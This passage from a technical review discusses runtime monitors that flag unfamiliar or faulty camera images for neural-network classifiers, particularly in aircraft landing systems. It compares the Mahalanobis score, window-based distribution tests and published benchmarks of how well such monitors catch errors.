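| None | 20.2% | 16.1% | 19.1% | 16.2% |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 40.0% | 19.2% |
| Thick fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 94.7% | 21.3% |
| Slight noise | 31.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 28.0% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 0.0% | 100% | 32.7% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 32.6% |

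The image-property monitor missed no errors in the images with slight noise, but only because it rejected nearly all of them, including the 68% on which the detector was right. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about as many images as it did without alteration, apparently because this blur does not push the four properties outside their usual ranges. The network-feature monitor missed most of the errors under every alteration. The researchers suggest that this monitor is also sensitive to anything that disturbs the network, and they recommend filtering out clearly unusual images first.

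### The Mahalanobis score

The best-known way to score a single input by distance comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class in the training data:

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ · Σ⁻¹ · (f(x) − μ_c)

In its basic form, the method works as follows:

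1. Engineers run the training images through the network and record f(x), the list of values in the layer just before the output.
2. They average these lists within each class c, which gives the class centre μ_c.
3. From the deviations around the class centres, they calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each value varies and how the values vary together. All classes share one matrix.
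4. In operation, the monitor calculates the squared distance from the new image to each class centre and keeps the smallest. The minus sign makes a higher score mean a more familiar image.
5. The monitor rejects the image if the score is at or below a threshold T.

The matrix Σ makes the score sensitive to unusual combinations of features. Suppose a class has two features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the centre, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4.2 and 80. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of points have a squared distance below 6.0, so a monitor with that limit accepts the first point and rejects the second (own calculations). Testing each feature separately would give the same result for both points.

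Researchers usually set T to the score that 95% of normal images exceed, so the detector raises a false alarm by rejecting the other 5%. If a landing camera delivers ten images a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average (own calculation). A real system would need either a much lower threshold, which would let more unfamiliar images through, or a rule that ignores isolated rejections.

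Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With T set in this way, the basic score rejected 54.5% of photographs of house numbers. Adjusting each image slightly before scoring and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers raised this to 96.4%. But the researchers tuned both steps on other house-number images, and engineers rarely know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. With a network trained on 100 classes, the full method rejected 91.9% of house numbers when tuned on house numbers, but only 41.9% when tuned on adversarial images.

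The basic score's performance also depends heavily on the network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested it on 44 image classifiers, again with T set so that 95% of normal images pass. On average, 42.5% of unfamiliar images also passed, ranging from 19.7% to 95.5% across networks. The paper attributes much of the problem to the assumption that every class has normally distributed features with the same covariance. In many networks, the length (norm) of the feature vector varies far more than this assumption allows, and images with short vectors look familiar regardless of their content. Plain black images often have short vectors, so a monitor could accept black images from a failed camera.

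Their remedy is to divide each feature list by its length before calculating anything. This improved the result for 41 of the 44 networks. One network that had failed 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images failed none after the change. The average share of unfamiliar images that passed also fell, though only to 34.9%.

### Sudden faults and slow drift

Suppose a landing camera takes ten images a second and something covers it for three frames. A working monitor that checks each image separately can reject the first black frame within a tenth of a second. In a window of 100 images, three black frames move the ECDF by at most 0.03, below the KS threshold of 0.136. The fault would have to last about 14 frames to reach that threshold by itself. Filling the first window also takes ten seconds, in which an aircraft at 140 knots flies 720 metres (own calculations).

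Testing a window of images is better for detecting slow drift than judging each image alone. Suppose a lens gradually mists over until a normally distributed feature has moved by half a standard deviation. A monitor that rejects the most extreme 5% of normal values would then reject 7.9%, a change that is hard to notice. The KS distance between the original and shifted distributions is 0.20, so a window of 100 independent images would usually reveal the shift (own calculations). However, images from one approach, like those from one drive, are not independent, so a window from a normal approach may also differ from the training data.

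*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, includes both gradual and sudden changes. In one scenario, a simulated machine wears out over 200 steps. Its behaviour is almost indistinguishable from normal at first, so detectors that look for single outliers find nothing, while CUSUM has an advantage. In another scenario, the observations jump to a new range at once, and Mahalanobis-style detectors catch the change almost perfectly.

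Almansour and Tonguz tested both kinds of monitor on the same aerial photographs. Their timings cover computation but not the wait for a window to fill, because that wait depends on how fast images arrive. For a landing aircraft, the wait could easily be longer than the computation.

### Three monitors that did little better than chance

Poor results like those in the landing study had been reported before. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three single-input monitors on 79 datasets. The first tries to rebuild each image with a neural network and raises an alarm if the copy is poor. The second stores ranges of internal values, like the network-feature monitor above. The third, ODIN, uses an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence. The datasets combined ordinary images with images of new classes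 or images altered by noise, severe camera faults, conditions such as snow and fog, or adversarial changes.

The researchers scored the monitors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is always wrong. They concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than a random detector. For example, when a classifier of German traffic signs received Belgian ones, the monitors scored 0.01, 0.23 and 0.03. Results also varied widely between conditions. On German signs, the first monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in thick fog.

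The monitors lowered performance on ordinary data. The sign classifier scored 0.96 alone, but the whole system scored between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor could cancel the classifier's answers.

Poorly set thresholds probably explain part of this failure. In the test with Belgian signs, ODIN flagged 99% of the ordinary German signs as unfamiliar, so its threshold was clearly wrong. The researchers had set it at the lowest confidence found on the training data. The classifier was also a small, old-fashioned network, and the benchmark did not include the Mahalanobis score.

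### Should a monitor look for unusual inputs or wrong predictions?

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would be a poor safety monitor. A classifier can be wrong on a familiar image and right on an unfamiliar one. They therefore want researchers to judge monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch and how many correct predictions they reject. (Several of these researchers also worked on the landing study, which uses this standard.)

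To test the argument, they simulated a perfect detector using the known origin of each image. They paired each of three image datasets with nine kinds of unusual data and ran two networks on all 27 combinations. When the unusual images came from new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors. It missed every error on familiar images. It did worse on altered images and adversarial attacks, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

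The 93% probably overstates the detector's performance in use, because it depends on the share of unusual images in the test. Suppose a classifier is right on 93% of familiar images and always wrong on new classes. If half of the images come from new classes, a detector that flags exactly those images catches 93% of the classifier's errors. If 1% do, which is more realistic for a working system, it catches 13% (own calculation).

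Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including the Mahalanobis score, and found that the ranking changed with the standard used. A monitor that is good at finding unusual images may therefore not be good at finding errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also uses errors as its standard, and points out that a classifier usually gets some images wrong even in its training data.

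Another objection is that "unusual" has no clear boundary. As Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of photographs step by step, one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in the images shows at which step they become out-of-distribution. The researchers suggest defining a *set* of images as out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. This definition is clearer and close to that of a harmful shift, but it does not apply to single images.

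The reply is that unfamiliar inputs deserve caution even when the prediction is right, because nobody has established how accurate the model is on them and a correct answer may be luck. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate in a new kind of weather is below 1%, engineers need the model to make no errors on 299 independent labelled images from that weather (own calculation). Ferreira and colleagues took this view of new classes and counted every rejection of them as correct. The landing study makes a similar argument for damaged images, which it calls a precautionary principle, and considers a high rejection rate acceptable because such images are rare.

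The reply is convincing for conditions that nobody has tested. It is weaker for fog or noise that engineers can simulate, because they can measure the detector's errors there and use them to decide which images to reject. It also assumes that the monitor uses a good definition of "unusual". On the unaltered landing images, the detector was wrong on 21.5% of the images that the image-property monitor rejected and 19.9% of those it accepted (own calculations). Rejecting the first group therefore improved safety very little, and each rejection may require the pilot to take over or abort the landing.

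Some monitors avoid the question by checking the output directly. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to reject faulty results. Its network locates several points on the runway and estimates how uncertain each one is. If no single aircraft position fits all the points within their uncertainty, at least one point must be wrong. This check could still miss a consistent mistake, such as the network taking a taxiway for the runway (own reasoning).

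### Using both kinds of monitor

A single-input monitor and a window test together would cover both sudden faults and slow drift. The system can discard one strange image and wait for the next, whereas a change across a whole window is a reason to hand over to the pilot. Neither method would catch ordinary errors on familiar images or a pure concept shift, and their false alarms would add up (own reasoning).

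The simplest combination counts how many images in a window the single-input monitor has rejected. The image-property monitor rejects 19.1% of unaltered landing images and 40.0% of lightly fogged ones. Assuming independent images, an alarm triggered by 15 or more rejections in a window of 50 would go off in about 4% of unaltered windows and 95% of foggy ones. Counting would not help with medium frosted blur, because the monitor rejects 19.4% of those images, almost the same rate as for unaltered ones, even though the detector's error rate has nearly doubled (own calculations).

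Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) combine the evidence more efficiently in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. Their method gives each input a p-value for how unusual it is compared with normal data. A betting test then checks for many small p-values within a short sliding window, so it can respond to a few very strange inputs or a longer run of mildly strange ones.

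It is hard to find measured results for a single-input monitor working together with a separate window test. The landing study combines only monitors that judge one image at a time, and Almansour and Tonguz compare the two kinds of monitor without combining them. An experiment on complete landing approaches, with both brief camera faults and slowly thickening fog, would show how much a window test adds and how many more landings it interrupts.
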